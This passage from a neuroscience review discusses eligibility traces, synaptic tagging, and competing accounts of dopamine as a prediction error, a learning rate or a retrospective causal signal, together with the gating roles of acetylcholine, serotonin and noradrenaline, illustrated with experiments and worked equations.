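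Two traces with different lifetimes can also stop learning. He and colleagues simulated a network in which a brief stimulus came one second before a reward, and the reward converted both traces at once. At first the network's activity died out soon after the stimulus. By the time of the reward, the weakening trace had faded more than the strengthening one, so connections within the network strengthened and its activity lasted longer. Once the activity lasted almost until the reward, the two traces were equally large and cancelled out. The network had learned the timing of the reward, although the reward signal never changed.

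Learning can therefore stop even if the signal, unlike a prediction error, does not fall to zero. But the simulation depends on the assumption that the weakening trace can build up to a higher level than the strengthening trace, which has not been measured.

In the hippocampus, neuromodulators can override the effect of firing order on a synapse. When the receiving neuron fired 10 milliseconds before its input, the synapse strengthened to 202% of baseline, which surprised Brzosko because the usual timing rule predicts weakening. Dopamine from the brain slice itself caused the strengthening. When drugs blocked the dopamine receptors, the same pairings weakened the synapse to 72% of baseline.

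Acetylcholine has the opposite effect. In *Sequential neuromodulation of Hebbian plasticity offers mechanism for effective reward-based navigation*, Brzosko, Zannone and colleagues (2017) used an order of firing that normally strengthened synapses in their brain slices to 135% of baseline. With acetylcholine present during the pairings, synaptic strength fell to 63%. When they washed out the acetylcholine and added dopamine immediately afterwards, it rose to 145%. Acetylcholine had no effect when added after the pairings. A tenth of the concentration prevented strengthening without causing weakening. Some experiments on rat hippocampus appear to conflict with these results.

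Brzosko and colleagues then built the sequence into a simulated animal searching an open field for a reward. Acetylcholine, which is plentiful during exploration, weakened the connections that drove each unsuccessful search, and dopamine strengthened those that drove a successful one. Including acetylcholine helped only modestly while the reward stayed in one place. When the researchers moved the reward to the opposite corner, the simulated animal gave up the old location and found the new one much sooner than a version without acetylcholine, whose connections did not change after a failure. Acetylcholine acted as a baseline because it caused unrewarded actions to weaken the connections that had produced them.

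Dopamine therefore acts more like a teaching signal in the hippocampus, where its presence or absence can reverse the direction of the change, than in Yagishita's experiments on the striatum. In those experiments, spines grew without a dopamine burst when a drug blocked the inhibition of CaMKII, which suggests that dopamine permits a change whose direction the pairings have already set. But Yagishita's experiments, like the earlier ones with blocked receptors, did not test whether a dip in dopamine would weaken the marked synapses.

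### Marks without joint activity

Some synapses in the hippocampus do not follow the timing rule at all. Many neurons there are place cells, which fire when an animal is in a particular place, called the cell's place field. In the CA1 region, a neuron can acquire a place field in a single pass if it produces a plateau potential, a long surge of voltage driven by calcium. Experimenters can create a place field at a chosen location by injecting current into the neuron to trigger a plateau as a mouse runs past that location.

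Gerstner and colleagues review slice experiments that reproduced the effect. The experimenters stimulated a group of inputs too weakly to make the CA1 neuron fire and triggered a plateau a second or two later. Five pairings were enough to strengthen the inputs greatly. The inputs also strengthened when the plateau came first. An input that arrives after the plateau cannot have helped cause it, so the strengthening depends on whether an input was active around the time of the plateau, before or after it.

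*Behavioral Time Scale Plasticity of Place Fields* argues that no rule based on close timing between the two neurons can account for this. Its alternative has two factors, the input's activity and the plateau. Each input leaves a strengthening trace, T₊, and a weakening trace, T₋, whatever the receiving neuron is doing. If W is the connection's strength on a scale from 0 to 1, and P is the signal that the plateau provides, then

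rate of change of W = [(1 − W) × T₊ − W × T₋] × P

A weak connection has more room to grow and a strong one has more to lose. If the mouse runs lap after lap with a plateau at the same spot, W settles at

W = I₊ / (I₊ + I₋)

where I₊ and I₋ measure how much each trace overlaps with the plateau signal. For an input active near the plateau, the strengthening overlap might be three times the weakening one, and W would approach 0.75. For an input active much farther along the track, the weakening overlap might be nine times the larger, and W would approach 0.1. Neither result depends on the starting strength, so an old place field elsewhere on the track eventually disappears as the new one forms. The model also predicts wider place fields for faster runners, who cover more ground before a trace fades.

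The support for a trace that depends on the input alone comes from *Bidirectional synaptic plasticity rapidly modifies hippocampal representations*, whose data Cone and Shouval's model builds on. Gerstner and colleagues had earlier proposed a way to keep the three factors. In the slices, many inputs arrived together and raised the receiving neuron's voltage by about 10 millivolts. They proposed that this rise could count as the second factor, even though the neuron did not fire, and the plateau as the third. This proposal can be tested, because a single input that raises the voltage by less than 2 millivolts should then leave no trace, and a plateau one second later should have no effect.

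Both readings are consistent with delayed conversion of a mark, but not with the requirement that the two neurons fire together, at least in this part of the hippocampus. A plateau is also confined to one neuron, whereas a broadcast reaches many. Gerstner and colleagues describe two possible origins for plateaus. A general signal of surprise might make all CA1 neurons ready to produce them, though only some then do. Alternatively, separate error signals might reach different neurons, in which case the brain would be sending much more detailed instructions than a single number.

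### From seconds to hours

The hour-long marks involved in consolidation, called tags, work slightly differently. A synapse strengthens within minutes of intense activity, before any further signal arrives, but keeps that strength only if the cell makes new proteins. According to Gerstner and colleagues, neuromodulators such as dopamine help trigger this protein production. The late signal therefore determines whether the existing change lasts.

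Frey and Morris demonstrated tagging in slices of rat hippocampus in 1997. They stimulated two separate inputs to the same group of neurons. Weak stimulation of one input normally strengthened its synapses, but the effect faded within hours. If they had already stimulated the other input strongly, the weakly stimulated synapses stayed strong. They proposed that the strong stimulation made the cells produce proteins, which any tagged synapse on those cells could capture, including the weakly stimulated ones. This explanation is known as synaptic tagging and capture.

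Moncada and Viola found a behavioural counterpart in 2007. They gave rats a shock for stepping off a platform, but it was too mild for the animals to remember the next day. Rats that also explored an unfamiliar arena close to the time of training did remember, even though the arena had nothing to do with the platform or the shock. A familiar arena had no such effect. The benefit required dopamine receptors and new proteins in the hippocampus.

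In 2016 Takeuchi and colleagues looked for the source of the dopamine. Their mice learned where to find food, and an unfamiliar experience soon afterwards made that memory last longer. Using light to activate neurons in the locus coeruleus, a small brainstem structure best known for releasing noradrenaline, had the same benefit. Blocking dopamine receptors in the hippocampus removed the benefit, but blocking noradrenaline receptors did not. Shutting down the midbrain area that supplies dopamine in most accounts of reward did not remove the effect of novelty either. These findings suggest that the dopamine came from the locus coeruleus, although the evidence that its neurons release dopamine is indirect.

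A significant event can therefore preserve a memory of something that did not cause it. The signal can help stabilize any tagged synapse it reaches, whether that synapse's activity led to the novelty or merely occurred in the same hour. Repeated trials can separate the rat's lever press from an incidental scratch, but an event that happens only once provides no such trials, so memories of unrelated things that happened around the same time can persist too.

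Exploring a new arena prolonged the rats' avoidance of stepping down from the platform. Novelty preserved the memory but left it aversive, as a gating signal should. If novelty had acted as a reward for whatever came before it, it should have made stepping down more attractive.

The tag lasts about an hour, whereas the theory requires traces of about a second. Gerstner and colleagues suggest that tagging may still support the theory, because the same molecular machinery could be tuned to a shorter time in other neurons. The traces in the striatum and cortex make this more plausible, but they do not establish that the tags and traces share a mechanism.

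### From slices to living animals

A slice has no behaviour and receives no rewards, so the experimenter supplies both the activity and the signal. He and colleagues acknowledge that puffs of concentrated neuromodulator may not resemble conditions in a living brain, and they repeated some experiments using light to release the tissue's own chemicals. The light still made many fibres fire together at a time the researchers chose, whereas in an animal the size and timing of the release would depend on what the animal noticed and expected. Brzosko kept the slices at 24–26°C, more than 10 degrees below a mouse's body temperature. If the marks consist of enzyme activity, they may well fade faster in a warm brain.

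Hong, Mesik and colleagues (2022) extended the cortical experiments to living mice in *Norepinephrine potentiates and serotonin depresses visual cortical responses by transforming eligibility traces*. They showed each mouse horizontal and vertical stripes in turn, and used light to release a neuromodulator only after the horizontal stripes. Noradrenaline increased the visual cortex's response to horizontal stripes and serotonin reduced it, while the response to vertical stripes stayed the same. Molecules that detach the relevant receptors from the synapse prevented both effects, as they had in slices.

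The rule found in slices held only partly in awake mice. When Hong and colleagues recorded individual neurons in these mice, noradrenaline shifted the cells' preferences towards the rewarded orientation, but serotonin had no effect until they anaesthetised the animals. They suggest that awake, restrained mice may already have high levels of serotonin, or may need a stronger signal to weaken synapses.

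One of their experiments relied on the brain's own neuromodulators, with none released artificially. If a young mouse has one eye closed for several days, its visual cortex comes to respond less to that eye. The same receptor-detaching molecules blocked such shifts in freely moving mice, which is good evidence that the brain converts traces in ordinary life. But the mice were adjusting to the loss of an eye's input, and nothing they did earned a reward. To show that a natural reward changes what an animal does by converting traces, researchers would need to follow the signal while the animal learns.

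## Dopamine in learning animals: error, learning rate or cause

Few researchers doubt that dopamine affects what an animal learns from a reward, but they disagree about how. In the standard account, a burst of dopamine carries a reward prediction error, which makes it a teaching signal. One rival account holds that dopamine sets the rate of learning and something else supplies the direction, which makes dopamine a gate. Another holds that an animal looks back from a reward to find its likely cause, and that dopamine marks the events that warrant this search.

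### The case for prediction error

In 1997 Schultz, Dayan and Montague compared recordings from macaque midbrains with the errors that temporal-difference learning would produce. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) reports that 55 to 80% of the dopamine neurons in those experiments fired more when a reward was unexpected. They also fired more at a cue that predicted reward. Their firing did not change when a fully expected reward arrived, and it fell when an expected reward failed to arrive.

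The error in the earlier example of the tone, click and pellet also moves from the reward to the earliest cue as the animal learns. The dip when an expected reward is omitted is the hardest part of the pattern to explain without a prediction. Nothing happens at that moment, so a neuron that responded to pleasure, or to anything striking, would have nothing to respond to. To pause then, dopamine neurons need input that reflects both the expected reward and its timing. Gershman (2017) points out that the account also explains why the response depends on the size and probability of the reward.

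Recordings alone cannot show that the signal causes learning. For that, researchers turned to blocking, an effect that the psychologist Leon Kamin demonstrated in rats in the late 1960s. A rat first learns that a tone predicts sugar. The experimenter then adds a light to the tone, and sugar still follows. When the light later appears alone, the rat largely ignores it, although sugar followed the light every time. If the tone already has a value of 1 and the two cues share a single prediction, then

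error = reward − (value of tone + value of light) = 1 − (1 + 0) = 0

and the light gains nothing. An artificial burst of dopamine at the sugar should restore the missing error and let the rat learn about the light.

Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues (2013) tested this prediction in *A Causal Link Between Prediction Errors, Dopamine Neurons and Learning*. Their rats earned sugar water by entering a port while a 30-second sound played. After two weeks of training, the researchers added a flashing light to the sound for four days. In one group, a laser activated dopamine neurons for a second each time the sugar water arrived. One control group received the same stimulation between trials, and another lacked the genetic change that makes the neurons respond to the laser.

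A day later, the light appeared without sugar or laser. On its first presentation, the rats that had received dopamine with their sugar spent more time in the port than either control group. Over all three test presentations, however, the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.055).

Steinberg and colleagues also tested whether extra dopamine could cancel a negative error. They replaced the expected sugar with water or nothing, and stimulated dopamine neurons when the sugar would have come. These rats kept going to the port much more than the controls. Some of the difference remained the next day without the laser, so the stimulation had changed what the rats had learned as well as how vigorously they behaved.

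To test whether the extra dopamine made the sugar itself more valuable, the researchers paired laser stimulation with one of two flavours of sugar water that rats liked equally. The rats did not come to prefer that flavour, which makes this explanation unlikely.

The error account's more surprising claim is that the burst at a learned cue is also an error, not the prediction itself. Maes, Schoenbaum and Iordanova (2020) tested this in *Causal evidence supporting the proposal that dopamine transients function as temporal difference* by suppressing dopamine at the start of a cue that already predicted reward. If the burst is an error, a new cue that leads only to the old one should gain no value, because the error was its only source. If the burst is the prediction, suppressing it should make the reward surprising again, and blocking should fail. The new cue gained no value, and blocking still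 occurred.

### Dopamine as a learning rate

The laser in the blocking test stayed on for a second at each reward, whereas a natural burst of firing lasts about 0.2 seconds or less. Steinberg and colleagues had checked in brain tissue and anaesthetised rats that their stimulation worked, but they did not know how much dopamine it released in an awake animal. Coddington, Lindo and Dudman (2023), in *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action*, adjusted their stimulation until it matched the response to a real reward, and reached a different conclusion.

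One proposal is that dopamine adjusts the size of each update to the animal's policy. In the three-factor rule, Δw = η × M × e, dopamine would then set the learning rate η, and another signal would supply M. In this model, that signal is a performance error, which measures how quickly the animal collected its reward compared with how quickly it expected to.

Their mice heard a half-second tone, and a drop of sweetened water arrived one second after it ended, whatever the mice did. They could still collect the water sooner by licking in advance or reacting faster when it came. Across nine mice, those with larger dopamine responses to reward in the first 100 trials tended to show less anticipatory behaviour 600 trials later (r = −0.85). If the response were the error that drives learning, larger responses should have led to more anticipatory behaviour. But the sample was small, and a correlation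 leaves room for other explanations.

A second experiment tested the idea directly by giving extra dopamine only on certain trials. A mouse that licks in advance is close to its best, so chance mostly makes it slower than expected. A mouse that has not licked is doing badly, so chance mostly makes it faster. Suppose the performance error is −0.2 on trials with licking and +0.2 on trials without, and the learning rate is 0.1. The tendency to lick then changes by −0.02 and +0.02 respectively. If extra dopamine doubles the learning rate, the changes become −0.04 and +0.04. Stimulating a mouse after it licks should therefore make it lick less in future, whereas a reward for licking would make it lick more.

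Coddington and colleagues roughly doubled the natural dopamine response at reward, in five mice only on trials when the animal had just licked and in six only on trials when it had not. The first group ended up licking less in anticipation than untreated mice and the second group more, as the learning-rate account predicts. When they gave four other mice longer stimulation after licking, several times larger than the natural response, licking increased instead, as if the dopamine were an error signal.

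This finding could reconcile the two sets of experiments, since the stimulation in the blocking test may also have exceeded anything a rat's own brain produces. This is a guess, because the two laboratories used different animals and patterns of light. However, Dudman's abstract for *Dissociable contributions of phasic dopamine activity to reward and prediction* reports that stimulation at the time of reward can be enough to make animals seek reward even when the stimulation matches the natural response in size.

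Responses to neutral stimuli are further evidence that dopamine affects the rate of learning. Kutlu (2022) found that new, neutral stimuli trigger dopamine in the nucleus accumbens of mice, and that the response fades as the stimuli become familiar. Mice that have grown used to a cue are later slow to learn that it predicts anything. Raising or lowering dopamine during familiarisation could shift this later learning in either direction. This result is hard to explain by value alone, because a cue that has never led to reward should produce no reward prediction error.

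### Looking back from the reward

Predicting the future from cues is demanding because an animal meets countless sights and sounds, few of which lead to anything. Rewards are much rarer, so an animal could save effort by waiting for a reward and then searching its memory for what came before. *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations* (Jeong, Taylor and colleagues, 2022) builds a learning model on this idea, called ANCCR (pronounced "anchor").

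The model estimates how often a cue precedes reward, and compares this with how often the cue would turn up by chance. A fan that hums all day precedes every pellet, but it also precedes every other moment, so it gets no credit. The model then uses Bayes' rule to turn the backward estimate into a forward prediction:

p(reward | cue) = p(cue | reward) × p(reward) / p(cue)

Suppose that in an hour a rat hears 20 tones and gets 10 pellets, each just after a tone. A tone preceded every pellet, so p(cue | reward) is 1. There were half as many pellets as tones, so the chance that a tone is followed by a pellet is 1 × 10/20, or 0.5. In this model, dopamine signals that an event is "a meaningful causal target", an event whose causes are worth learning. Food is such an event from the start, and a cue becomes one once the animal has learned that it leads to food.

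In most experiments this signal looks much like a prediction error, so Jeong and colleagues devised eleven tests in which the two accounts made different predictions. By their analysis, the retrospective account did better in all of them. They measured dopamine in the nucleus accumbens core, where support for the error account is strongest.

In the simplest test, mice that had never been in an experiment received drops of sugar water at random times, 12 seconds apart on average. The first drops should be the most surprising, so a prediction error should start high and fall slightly as the mice come to expect sugar in that place. Instead, the dopamine response rose in every mouse. The mice licked eagerly from the first drop, so they didn't need time to discover that they liked it. The response was also larger after a long wait than after a short one, whereas a prediction error should be larger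 when a drop comes sooner than expected.

Another test used two cues in sequence, followed by sugar. The researchers suppressed dopamine starting at the second cue and ending when the sugar arrived. In a temporal-difference model, the first cue gains value only through prediction errors at later events, so this should have stopped the mice from learning, but all of them learned.

This result can be reconciled with that of Maes and colleagues, who did prevent learning by suppressing dopamine at a cue. In their procedure no reward followed the new cue, so it was connected with reward only through the old one. Here the sugar came every time, so a mouse that looks back from the sugar to what preceded it can connect it directly with the first cue. There is a clearer conflict over when dopamine responses occur within a trial. Amo and colleagues reported in 2022 that the response shifts gradually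 backwards from reward to cue during learning, as temporal-difference models predict. Jeong and colleagues looked for that shift and saw only a growing response at the cue.

### Fewer rewards, more learning from each

Modellers who use error models usually treat the learning rate as a number they can choose freely, and assume that more pairings in a day produce more learning. *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, by Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), contradicts that assumption. The study used 101 mice in 13 groups and came from the laboratory that developed the retrospective account.

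Thirsty mice heard a quarter-second tone, and a drop of sugar water followed a second later. The groups differed in how long they waited before the next tone. Mice that waited about 60 seconds had 50 pairings a day and took an average of 94 pairings to start licking at the tone. Mice that waited 600 seconds had six pairings a day and took an average of 8.8. The dopamine response to the tone appeared sooner than the licking, after 36 pairings in the first group and 3.6 in the second.

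| Wait between trials | Average pairings to learn | Pairings × wait |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 176 | 88 minutes |
| 60 seconds | 94 | 94 minutes |
| 300 seconds | 16.7 | 84 minutes |
| 600 seconds | 8.8 | 88 minutes |
| 3,600 seconds | 3.6 | 216 minutes |

As the wait between pairings rose from 30 to 600 seconds, mice learned proportionally more from each pairing, so the total time they needed hardly changed. Mice given a tenth as many pairings in the same time learned just as well. This proportionality had to fail at some point, since an animal cannot learn from less than one pairing, and it no longer held at a wait of an hour, when mice needed 3.6 pairings instead of the predicted 1.3.

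The retrospective account explains the rule as follows. An animal updates its estimate of how often the tone precedes reward only when a reward arrives. It also keeps track, all the time, of how common tones and rewards are in general. Bayes' rule combines the two sensibly only if both cover the same stretch of the past. When rewards are rare, each one must therefore count for more:

learning per reward = k × time between rewards

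where k is a constant. In a period of length T, the number of rewards is T divided by the time between them, so the total learning is k × T, and the spacing cancels out. If k is 0.01 per minute, ten rewards a minute apart contribute 0.01 each, and a single reward after ten minutes contributes 0.1.

Mice with longer waits also got fewer rewards each day, so they might have learned faster because they were thirstier or had more nights to consolidate each pairing. Burke and colleagues gave another group six pairings a day with a 60-second wait, and these mice learned as slowly as those given 50. Keeping mice in the apparatus for another 55 minutes afterwards did not speed up learning. Mice that heard extra unrewarded tones during a 600-second wait learned no more slowly.

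The most informative controls changed the rewards but not the timing of the tones. When sugar followed only half of the tones, mice needed 45 rewards to learn, about half as many as mice that always got sugar. Both groups had heard about the same number of tones, 87 against 94, so the unrewarded tones had not slowed learning. But two of the ten mice on half rewards never showed the behaviour, and the rest ended up licking less than half as often as the mice that always got sugar. Another group got free chocolate milk between the sugar trials. If the time since any reward mattered, this should have slowed learning to about 27 pairings. The mice took 12, so learning depended mainly on the time since the last reward of the same kind.

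The dip in dopamine when a reward is omitted, the best evidence for the error account, also appeared late. In mice that got sugar half the time, a dopamine response to the tone appeared after 25 omissions on average, but the dip appeared only after 107. In a standard temporal-difference model, the two should develop together, because an omission produces a negative error as soon as the cue has gained value.

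These mice learned that a tone predicted sugar, and they did not have to do anything to earn it. Burke and colleagues expect that repetition still helps with learning skills, because skills require fine discriminations or movements. The rule also held for punishment. When shocks were three times as far apart, mice learned to freeze at a warning tone after a third as many pairings.

### How defenders of the error account respond

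One response is to keep the error and let the learning rate vary, which Burke and colleagues tried themselves. They scored each model with the Akaike information criterion, which penalises poor fit and extra parameters, so lower scores are better. An ordinary temporal-difference model scored 445.5 and the retrospective model 347.2. Making the temporal-difference model's learning rate proportional to the time between rewards improved its score to 352.7, which closed most of the gap. However, the revised model still needed more total time at longer spacings and did not reproduce the size of the dopamine response.

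Burke and colleagues call this repair ad hoc, because temporal-difference learning updates at every moment and gives no reason for the learning rate to depend on the interval between rewards. This is a fair criticism of the theory's elegance, but the spacing result alone doesn't rule out a brain that combines a prediction error with a separately controlled learning rate.

A more general defence is that a prediction error depends on which situation the animal thinks it is in, which experimenters have to guess. In 2013, for example, researchers found that dopamine climbs steadily as a rat approaches a reward it fully expects, when the error should be near zero. Dudhabhate and Costa describe a simple fix. If the animal's estimate of value rises more and more steeply as it nears the goal, each step brings a small positive error, and these errors produce the climb in dopamine.

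Jeong and colleagues accept that some unknown set of assumptions could make the error account fit their data, but they object that a theory that allows any such assumptions cannot be proved wrong. The objection is reasonable, but their side uses the same freedom, as a dispute over free rewards shows.

Suppose a tone always precedes sugar, and the experimenter starts giving extra sugar between the tones, either unannounced or announced by a different cue. A mouse that looks back from each reward finds the original tone before the same share of rewards in both conditions, so its trust in the tone should fall equally. A mouse that looks forward from the tone should lose more trust in it when the extra sugar is unannounced, because that sugar makes the place itself seem rewarding and the tone then adds less information. Qian and colleagues ran this comparison and found that unannounced rewards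 weakened the response to the tone more than announced ones, which favours forward prediction.

*Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, which defends the retrospective account, praises the experiment's design but calls the conclusion premature, because mice may treat two cues that precede the same reward as partly equivalent. If so, announced rewards would help preserve a general link between cues and sugar, and so protect what the mice learned about the original tone. This reply is plausible, but it adds an assumption about how mice represent their surroundings. Until someone measures those representations independently, behaviour and dopamine recordings won't settle which account is right.

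### More than one signal

The dispute so far has been about dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, but the signal can be quite different elsewhere. Dudhabhate and Costa report that dopamine neurons with different targets have different genetic profiles and patterns of activity, and many of these patterns look nothing like a prediction error. In the original recordings, a fifth to almost half of the neurons did not fit the prediction-error account. In November 2026, The Transmitter's *How the brain learns about the nutrient content of food* described a newly found pathway that releases dopamine in the left amygdala, a region involved in emotional learning, and allows an animal to associate flavours with nutrients.

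Groups led by Masset and by Sousa reported in 2025 that some of these differences are in the reward sizes and delays to which dopamine neurons are tuned. Suppose one neuron halves the value of a reward for each second of delay and another multiplies it by 0.9. A reward of 1 in one second and a reward of 2 in two seconds would both produce a value of 0.5 in the first neuron, but values of 0.9 and 1.62 in the second. The two responses together therefore distinguish rewards that the first neuron's response alone does not. A population of such neurons could let an animal learn when a reward will come and how large it will be, as well as its average value.

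Dopamine also contributes to learning that has little to do with how good an outcome is. Seitz, Hoang and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Dopamine errors drive excitatory and inhibitory components of backward conditioning*, using a cue that came after the reward instead of before it. Animals normally learned how the cue related to that particular reward, but they did not when the researchers suppressed dopamine neurons at the moment the reward gave way to the cue. The cue had not become unpleasant or easy to ignore, so a change in its value cannot explain the result. Garr, Cheng and Jeong (2024) report a related finding in *Mesostriatal dopamine is sensitive to changes in specific cue-reward contingencies*.

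In 2025, Greenstreet and colleagues described a dopamine signal about actions that does not encode value. Such a signal could help build a habit without marking its outcome as worthwhile. An animal trained by it might repeat an action for which it has no goal in the sense used here.

Other results link dopamine more closely to goals. Dudhabhate and Costa cite evidence that the dopamine response to a particular reward falls at once when that reward becomes less desirable, whereas the tone's learned value in the theory section outlasted the rat's hunger. The neurons must therefore receive information about the reward's identity and current value, which a single stored value does not contain. In response, several theorists have proposed models in which different dopamine neurons have their own value functions, one for each kind of reward or feature.

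All this weakens the idea that dopamine is one number, but it is still mostly consistent with dopamine being a broadcast. Separate signals for the amygdala, or for sugar and chocolate milk, can narrow down the kind of thing an animal learns about, but they don't identify the particular sight, sound or movement that caused the reward.

### What each account would preserve

Suppose a rat has learned that a tone predicts a pellet, and the experimenter then empties the feeder. On the error account, every tone without a pellet produces a negative error, so the tone loses its value. On the retrospective account, only a reward triggers an update, so the link between tone and pellet stays the same, and the rat stops responding because it learns that pellets have become rare. Jeong and colleagues found that mice still had a dopamine response to a cue that no longer brought a reward, well after they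 had stopped licking. An association that seems to be gone may therefore still exist and affect behavior again when the reward returns.

Free pellets should have the opposite effect. A simple error model that considers only the period from tone to pellet predicts no change in the tone's value, because a pellet still follows every tone. The retrospective account predicts a weaker link, because a growing share of pellets arrives without a tone first. When Jeong and colleagues added free rewards, the dopamine response to the cue fell, and it fell faster than when they withheld reward altogether. If they are right, the way to remove an unwanted association is to supply the same reward without the cue.

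Under the error account, whatever the animal learns first also has an advantage. Once a lamp fully predicts the pellet, a lever that appears later gets little credit, even if the lever operates the feeder. The rat could learn about the lever only if the outcome differed from what the lamp predicted.

On the learning-rate account, a burst of dopamine enlarges whatever change the performance error specifies, whether that change preserves a representation or discards it. Dopamine can therefore hold back the learning of a useful habit, as it did in the mice that received extra dopamine after licking. Someone who controlled only the dopamine could decide how much a rat learns at any given time, but they would also have to control the performance error to decide what the rat comes to prefer.

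## Acetylcholine, serotonin and noradrenaline: additional gates on learning

A prediction error determines whether an animal's expectations go up or down. Learning also depends on how far one surprise shifts those expectations, how much a delayed reward is worth, and how often the animal tries something other than its best option so far. Several theories propose that acetylcholine, serotonin and noradrenaline control these settings. The settings matter for goals because two animals that receive identical rewards can develop different preferences if one learns faster or discounts the future more steeply.

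### Two ways to divide the work

In 2002 the computational neuroscientist Kenji Doya matched four neuromodulators to four quantities in temporal-difference learning, using a version of the error that includes a factor γ:

δ = reward + γ × V(next situation) − V(previous situation)

Doya assigned the error δ to dopamine. Acetylcholine sets the learning rate α, the fraction of δ that goes into each update. Serotonin sets γ, the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks a future reward for each step of delay. Noradrenaline sets β, which controls how consistently the animal picks the option it values most. A common rule for two options is

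probability of choosing the better option = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × difference in value))

If the values differ by 1, the animal picks the better option 73% of the time when β is 1 and 99% of the time when β is 5.

Suppose a rat can have one pellet now or three pellets after four steps. With γ at 0.5, the three pellets are worth 3 × 0.5⁴, or about 0.19, and the rat takes the single pellet. With γ at 0.9, they are worth about 1.97, and the rat waits. The rewards are the same in both cases, so in Doya's scheme a change in serotonin alone could reverse the preference. Noradrenaline would affect learning less directly, by changing how often the rat tries levers other than its current favourite. This changes no connection itself, but a rat that never tries another lever can't learn that it has started delivering pellets.

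In 2005 Angela Yu and Peter Dayan proposed a different division of roles, in which acetylcholine signals expected uncertainty and noradrenaline signals unexpected uncertainty. Expected uncertainty is the known unreliability of a cue in a familiar setting, as when food follows a tone on only 70% of trials. Unexpected uncertainty arises when events depart so far from the animal's predictions that the setting may have changed. In their model the two interact, so an animal used to unreliable cues needs more evidence before it concludes that the setting has changed.

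### How much one surprise should count

Suppose a rat expects 5 pellets from a feeder and gets 9. How far it should revise its estimate depends on how the feeder works. Let U be the rat's uncertainty about the feeder's current average, and N the random variation around that average, with both expressed as variances (squares of the typical deviation). Statistical theory gives the best learning rate as

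α = U / (U + N)

One feeder might have a nearly constant average but often deliver far more or less than that average, so that U is 1 and N is 9. The learning rate is then 0.1, and the rat should expect 5.4 pellets next time. Another feeder might always deliver close to its current average, but that average might drift a long way between trials, so that U is 9 and N is 1. The learning rate is then 0.9, and the rat should expect 8.6 pellets.

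Both feeders surprise the rat equally, because the variance of its errors, U + N, is 10 in each case. A typical error is about 3.2 pellets. Piray and Daw (2024), in *Computational processes of simultaneous learning of stochasticity and volatility in humans*, identify this as the main difficulty, since noise and change both make observations more variable but require opposite adjustments. To tell the feeders apart, the rat has to use the order of deliveries. After a delivery of 9, the erratic feeder usually goes back to about 5, while the wandering feeder stays near 9.

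Now suppose the erratic feeder delivers 15 pellets. The error of 10 is more than three times the typical size, and ordinary noise would produce one that large only about once in 600 trials. Someone may have replaced the feeder, which would make the old estimate nearly useless. If U rises to 81, the learning rate rises to 0.9 and the rat should expect 14 pellets.

Known noise therefore lowers the best learning rate, while a suspected change in the rules raises it. This makes the two theories hard to merge. If acetylcholine signaled only noise, it would rise exactly when a chemical that set the learning rate should fall. It can play both roles only if "expected uncertainty" also includes the animal's own ignorance, U, which raises the learning rate.

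People learn faster when the world becomes more changeable, whether the outcomes are good or bad. Pulcu and Browning (2025), in *Humans adapt rationally to approximate estimates of uncertainty*, note that there is less evidence that people respond sensibly to noise. Most studies also kept people in one environment for a long time, so a learning rate that someone worked out on the spot looks the same as one they had learned to use there.

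Simoens and colleagues (2026) separated fast from slow changes in people's learning rates in *Two time scales of adaptation in human learning rates*. Participants fished for crabs on six islands in short blocks of trials, and each island required a different initial learning rate. Within a block, people's learning rates fell as they gained experience. Over the whole experiment, they also learned a characteristic rate for each island.

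The clearest evidence comes from the first trial after a return to an island. Suppose someone fishes at position 40 and the crab turns up at 60. If they move to 50, their learning rate is 0.5, and if they move only to 44, it is 0.2. They have had nothing to adapt to yet in that block, so a consistent difference between islands must come from memory. In brain scans, activity patterns in the central orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the eyes, differed more between two islands when their learning rates were further apart. That correlation doesn't show which chemical, if any, sets the rate.

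The result matters for continual learners because it means the agent learns the gate itself. Someone who has found a place predictable will treat the next surprise there as noise, even on the first trial. If the rewards there have changed permanently, the person's old preferences will persist longer than they would in a new place.

### Acetylcholine: storing and recalling

The neuroscientist Michael Hasselmo proposes a different role for acetylcholine, switching a memory network between storing and recalling. These processes conflict in the hippocampus because they use the same connections. The hippocampus stores a pattern by strengthening connections among neurons that are active together, and recalls it when part of the pattern reactivates the rest through those connections.

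The conflict appears when the network from the earlier example, which already recognises apples, is shown a pear. Suppose each fruit activates ten neurons and they share five. The shared five also activate the other five apple neurons, so fifteen neurons are active instead of ten. Hebb's rule then adds 50 connections, counting both directions, between the five apple-only neurons and the five pear-only neurons. From then on, showing the network either fruit tends to activate the neurons for both.

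In Hasselmo's account, acetylcholine prevents this by weakening transmission through the connections inside the network while leaving the input from the senses strong, so only the ten pear neurons are active. It also makes the internal connections easier to change. A connection that transmits weakly can still change readily because input from the senses activates the neurons on both sides of it. When acetylcholine falls, the internal connections transmit strongly again and the network can recall what it has stored.

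People who take drugs that block acetylcholine receptors find it hard to learn new words but can still recall words they learned beforehand, as the account predicts. The account also explains how knowledge that shares neurons with something new can be partly protected, whereas a simple gate could not protect it at all. The protection is only partial because the connections among the five shared neurons still change. The account does not explain why acetylcholine turned strengthening into weakening in the hippocampal slices.

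If Hasselmo is right, acetylcholine affects both which representations are active, and so available for a broadcast signal to select, and how much their connections change.

### Do pauses open a window for dopamine?

In the striatum, acetylcholine comes mainly from local neurons called cholinergic interneurons. They make up only a few per cent of the cells but branch very widely. Recordings from monkeys showed that neurons presumed to be of this type fire steadily, about five times a second, and fall silent for 150 to 250 milliseconds after an important cue. Morris and colleagues found that these pauses coincided with bursts of dopamine that carried prediction errors. They proposed that the pause determines when to learn, and dopamine how. Written as an extension of the three-factor rule, the idea is

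Δw = η × G × M × e

where G is 1 during a pause and 0 otherwise.

Duhne, Mohebi and colleagues (2024), in *A mismatch between striatal cholinergic pauses and dopaminergic reward prediction errors*, tested whether the two events coincide. The monkey studies had inferred the cell type from the firing pattern. This study made cholinergic neurons in rats sensitive to red light, so that a cell could be identified by its firing within 10 milliseconds of a flash. The researchers recorded 100 cholinergic neurons in 12 rats, across three regions of the striatum, and compared their firing with dopamine release in the same regions in other rats.

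Each rat held its nose in a port until it heard a burst of noise, then poked its nose into another port on the left or right. On some trials the food hopper clicked and a pellet arrived. Each side had a 10, 50 or 90% chance of producing a pellet, and these chances changed without warning, so the same click could be more or less surprising.

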